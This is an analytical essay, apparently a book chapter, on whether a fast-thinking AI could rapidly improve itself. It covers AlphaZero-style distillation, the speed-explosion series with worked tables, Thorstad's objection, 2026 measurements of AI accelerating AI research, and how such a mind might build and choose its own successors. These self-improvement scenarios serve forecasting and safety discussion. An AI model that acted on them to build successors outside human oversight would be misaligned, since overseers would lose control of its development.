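Much of this work takes patience more than genius. A researcher thinks of a change to how a model learns, trains small models with and without it, compares them on text outside their training data, and keeps the change if it helps. Genewein and colleagues attribute most past gains in the efficiency of AI algorithms to the accumulation of many small changes, with only a few breakthroughs. A mind with human judgement and a subjective century to work could find many small changes, but it would have to wait for every training run, as the researchers in the slow corporations argument would.

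A copied human brain would be harder to improve than a trained model. Its makers might have reproduced it without understanding why it works, so they would have no procedure to refine. The developer of a trained model can rerun the known procedure that produced it with more data, more computation or a better learning rule.

### Turning long thought into quick answers

A fast mind could also learn from its own step-by-step reasoning, as people do when they practise. A child who works out 7 × 8 by addition often enough comes to remember the answer, and can spend the time saved on harder sums. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) reviews research on human experts such as firefighters and reports the same pattern. Novices reason slowly and often get the answer wrong, while experts recognise the situation and know at once what to do.

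DeepMind turned this into a training method. AlphaZero's neural network immediately gives a probability for each possible move in a position and an estimate of who will win. Before each move in a training game, these guesses guide a search of about 800 steps, which usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. Training then adjusts the network so that its first guesses are closer to the moves the search found and its estimates are closer to the actual results. The next search therefore starts from better guesses and finds better moves.

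AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor at the game of Go, shows how much a network can absorb this way. In 2017 DeepMind rated its network at 3,055 when it played its first guess every time. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 was rated 3,144, but it needed a search running on 176 graphics chips. The later network could therefore play almost as well without search as the earlier program could after a long one. This is better judgement in the sense used here, since the network reached better conclusions for a given amount of thinking. Search still improved its play, raising AlphaGo Zero's rating to 5,185.

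Language models can learn in a similar way. In January 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI described two versions of its model Kimi k1.5. The version that reasoned at length solved 77.5 per cent of the problems on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. Moonshot used it to help train a version that gave much shorter answers, which solved 60.8 per cent. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time that had no training in long reasoning, solved about 9 per cent. The shorter answers still averaged about 3,300 tokens, so the model had not learned to recognise the solutions immediately.

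Some problems probably can't be solved without working through the steps. In 2024, researchers at Meta tried to train a model to immediately give the answers it had previously reached by reasoning step by step. They succeeded on several tasks but failed on mathematics problems with many steps. A network with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited number of steps in series before it produces a word, so it has to write out any calculation that needs more. Similarly, a person can learn to recognise a common chess position at sight, but not to multiply any two 50-digit numbers that way.

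Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that developers already use models that reason at length to produce better training data for their successors. Microsoft AI (2026), however, built its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch because it considers ability copied from another model faster to acquire but harder to steer.

The method works only where answers can be checked, for example against the rules of Go or the AIME's answer key. A mind that trained itself on its own unchecked theories about a foreign minister would believe them sooner, but the theories would be no more likely to be true.

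### The speed explosion

A fast mind could also work on making itself faster. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff argued in 1985 that this could lead to runaway progress. Yudkowsky's short version of the argument from 1996, quoted in Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010), assumes that computing speed doubles with every two subjective years of work. Once machines as capable as people do the work, the first doubling takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and so on.

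If each doubling takes the same subjective time *T*, the calendar times add up to

*T* + *T*/2 + *T*/4 + *T*/8 + … = 2*T*.

The first *n* doublings take 2*T*(1 − 1/2ⁿ), which approaches 2*T* without reaching it. If *T* is two years, the tenth doubling would end a day or two before the end of the fourth year, and the twentieth would take two minutes.

The philosopher Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and separates it from Good's intelligence explosion, because either could happen without the other. He assumes that speeding up a mind without changing it in any other relevant way does not make it more intelligent. A speed explosion alone would therefore produce an enormously faster mind with ordinary judgement. But Chalmers thinks the two ideas work particularly well together. If each generation of machines were twice as fast as the last and also 10 per cent more intelligent, the machines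 would be almost seven times as intelligent after twenty generations, though it is unclear what that would mean. All twenty generations would still be complete within four years.

Chalmers accepts that physics rules out infinite speed but doubts that human brains are anywhere near the limit. He notes that Yudkowsky later marked the 1996 essay as obsolete and no longer endorses its argument from hardware trends.

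The series breaks down long before it reaches any physical limit, because the machines need new chips, and thinking faster doesn't make chip factories run faster. Suppose making the chips for each doubling takes a year, however quickly the machines design them. As the design time shrinks towards zero, progress settles at one doubling a year, which would be extraordinarily fast but not an explosion.

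Each doubling may also take more thought than the last. If it takes *r* times as much, the calendar times become *T*, *T*(*r*/2), *T*(*r*/2)² and so on. For *r* below 2, they add up to *T*/(1 − *r*/2), so the explosion still happens, but later. At *r* = 2, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed, and every doubling takes *T*. Above 2, each doubling takes longer than the one before. The table shows how long ten doublings, which increase speed about a thousandfold, would take if the first needs two years of thought.

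| Extra thought for each doubling | Thinking only | With a year of chip-making per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| None (*r* = 1) | 4 years | 14 years |
| Half as much again (*r* = 1.5) | 7.5 years | 17.5 years |
| Twice as much (*r* = 2) | 20 years | 30 years |
| Two and a half times as much (*r* = 2.5) | 66.5 years | 76.5 years |

### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), argues that believers in an intelligence explosion have not justified their assumption that growth would keep accelerating. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Thorstad's evidence includes Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. A team led by the economist Nicholas Bloom found that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Thorstad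 adds that bottlenecks and physical limits would slow growth, and that performance often improves only steadily, as in chess, while computing power multiplies.

If doubling the number of transistors also doubled speed, the evidence from chips would be less damaging to a speed explosion than it sounds. The number of transistors doubled about 21 times over the period, so an 18-fold increase in researchers means that each doubling took about 15 per cent more research than the last. That would put *r* at 1.15, and with *T* at two years, the series would still finish in under five years. But from about 2005 the clock speed of ordinary processors stayed at a few billion cycles per second, while chip makers went on doubling the number of transistors. The extra transistors are more useful for running many minds at once than for making one mind faster.

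Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gave a more general answer to such objections in 2025. They considered only software improvements, which do not need a new chip factory. If doubling total research effort more than doubles what software can do with the same chips, progress accelerates even though ideas are getting harder to find. They argued that past data make this plausible.

How much speed helps also depends on why ideas seem to get harder to find. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the way science is organised, since nobody can read more than a tiny part of what others publish. Another commenter, a physicist, replied that the easy discoveries had already been made. The first experiments on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, had been fairly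 simple, but within a few years a publishable one was "insanely hard". A single fast mind could solve the first problem by reading everything itself, but it would find the experiments as hard as anyone else does.

Thorstad's objection is strong against the claim that a mind could surpass all human understanding within a week, but weaker against the claim that it could become a somewhat better diplomat than anyone in the ministry, which might take only a few rounds of improvement. Genewein and colleagues expect the growth curve to flatten eventually, but they say nobody knows where.

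### AI research in 2026

By 2026 AI was doing enough AI research for outsiders to try to measure its effect. The closest look was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

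The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Still, the study supports the idea that machines can help produce better machines. It can't show that speed alone would be enough, because Anthropic's AI assistants were also becoming more capable, and the company could run many of them at once.

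Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes the process as a loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to the total research effort, and the effort produces more capable AI. He regards the doubling as evidence against the strictest bottleneck theories, which predict that extra labour will make little difference unless computing power also grows faster. He still thinks a shortage of computing power could slow research later. A mind that was merely fast would add labour to this loop without being more capable. The doubling is weak evidence that such a mind could speed up research much further, because under Amdahl's law even unlimited thinking speed would only double the pace of research if half of the work were thinking.

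In a personal post, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) takes a bolder view. She calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This is much like the halving series, and it also depends on later steps not becoming too hard, which Davidson thinks "could go either way".

OpenAI's record of its pretraining loss is better evidence about judgement. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki (2026) published the record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argued that better prediction is central to progress in AI. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to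 produce groundbreaking mathematics. If the figures use natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37 per cent, and the newest model about 47 per cent.

Reasoning at length does not lower the loss, according to the same summary. The loss therefore roughly measures the information a model has stored and the patterns it detects before any extra reasoning. A larger model does more arithmetic for each token, so comparing models of different sizes by their loss does not quite hold the amount of thinking fixed.

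Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, or seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and from models that reason before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates a general acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, though it warns that tasks with hard-to-check answers may not have seen the same gains. So models first learned to make better use of time, and in 2026 the underlying pretrained models improved too.

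We would expect that order if long reasoning had helped to build better models, but there are other explanations. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that once it solved the problem, it could then have applied two years of ordinary human research and a stock of unused computing power all at once. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the graph comes from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of test data. In December, Kaplan (2026) published a falling loss curve for Anthropic's models as well, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and noted that loss doesn't reflect what models learn after pretraining.

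METR's tests of AI research skills measure how much work models can do, but give little information about their speed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that these skills were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), time horizons doubled every four months in METR's original results, and the update, which adds much longer tasks, shows some abilities still improving exponentially. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under different assumptions. The horizons themselves were less certain, and one kind of systematic error could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

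These figures don't settle whether progress will keep accelerating. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) anticipated this problem in *When AI Builds AI*, their report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Some participants expected explosive progress. On other views, progress would fizzle out as each gain took more effort, stall at tasks that AI could not do, or keep creating new kinds of work for people. All these views allow for rapid early progress, so a doubling at one company fits any of them. Toner and colleagues found that each side could also explain away awkward evidence by calling a bottleneck temporary or saying that AI had so far automated only the easy tasks.

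### Finishing first

Better judgement gives the fast mind an advantage only if its rivals do not acquire it at about the same time. Suppose that designing a better mind takes ten years of human-equivalent thinking and 100 days of training. The largest training runs usually take three to four months, according to outside estimates that gw cites. A mind with a speed-up factor of 365 would finish in 110 days, and a rival with a factor of 100 would finish in about 137. The faster mind thinks more than three and a half times as fast as its rival, but it would have better judgement for less than four weeks.

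A ministry with no fast machine would be ten years behind, unless it could copy the new mind. If it could ask the new mind enough questions, it could train its own model on the answers and acquire some of the same judgement much more cheaply. The owner would therefore have good reason to keep the new mind hidden. Companies already guard information that could help competitors. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove details that could speed up other developers, and Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the loss figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Toner and colleagues warn that AI research could accelerate enormously inside a company with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside it.

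Rivals could also agree to slow the conversion. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal that each company commit not to go below a certain loss until it can better understand and monitor its models. This would limit judgement more than speed, because a company could run a permitted model on faster chips without changing its loss.

### Recognising a better mind

A mind with ordinary judgement must also be able to tell which of its designs is best. This takes no insight if an automatic test exists. Evolution produced the human brain without any judgement, because some animals left more descendants than others. Pretraining loss is a much quicker test, and comparing two losses takes no judgement either. But as Yudkowsky remarked in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. So the fast mind could be sure that it had built a better predictor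 of text without knowing whether it had built a better negotiator.

Current models have had mixed results in judging research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in which an AI system predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks. It was right 64 per cent of the time on ideas about language processing, compared with 49 per cent for human experts. This suggests that an AI system can sometimes recognise a good idea before anyone tests it, at least when the test gives a numerical result.

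METR's models did much worse when they had to decide what to measure. Newsroom America reports that METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, and that its staff found none of the tests useful. A speed superintelligence should be able to design tests as well as a person can, since it has human judgement by definition. But people also find it hard to design a good test of diplomacy.

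According to Sotala's review, people develop real expertise in fields that give them quick and clear feedback, such as chess, mathematics and weather forecasting. Intelligence analysts are among those who perform poorly, because each case is different and they may never learn whether they were right. Yet people can improve at political forecasting when someone scores their predictions. In the Good Judgement Project, a large forecasting contest, the best participants had an average error of 0.25 after the first year, compared with 0.37 for the other participants, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. By the end of the second year, the best had reduced their error to 0.07, and they did better than professional analysts who had access to secret information.

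A fast mind could choose among its possible successors in the same way, by scoring their forecasts. The contest's questions included whether Robert Mugabe would cease to be president of Zimbabwe by a certain date, and nobody could score the forecasts until he left office or the date passed. At a speed-up factor of 365, waiting a month for results would take 30 subjective years. The mind could instead test its successors on past negotiations, if it could find some they had not learned about in training. Otherwise it might produce a hundred candidate diplomats within a week but have to wait for the ministry to reply to several drafts before it knew which one to send.
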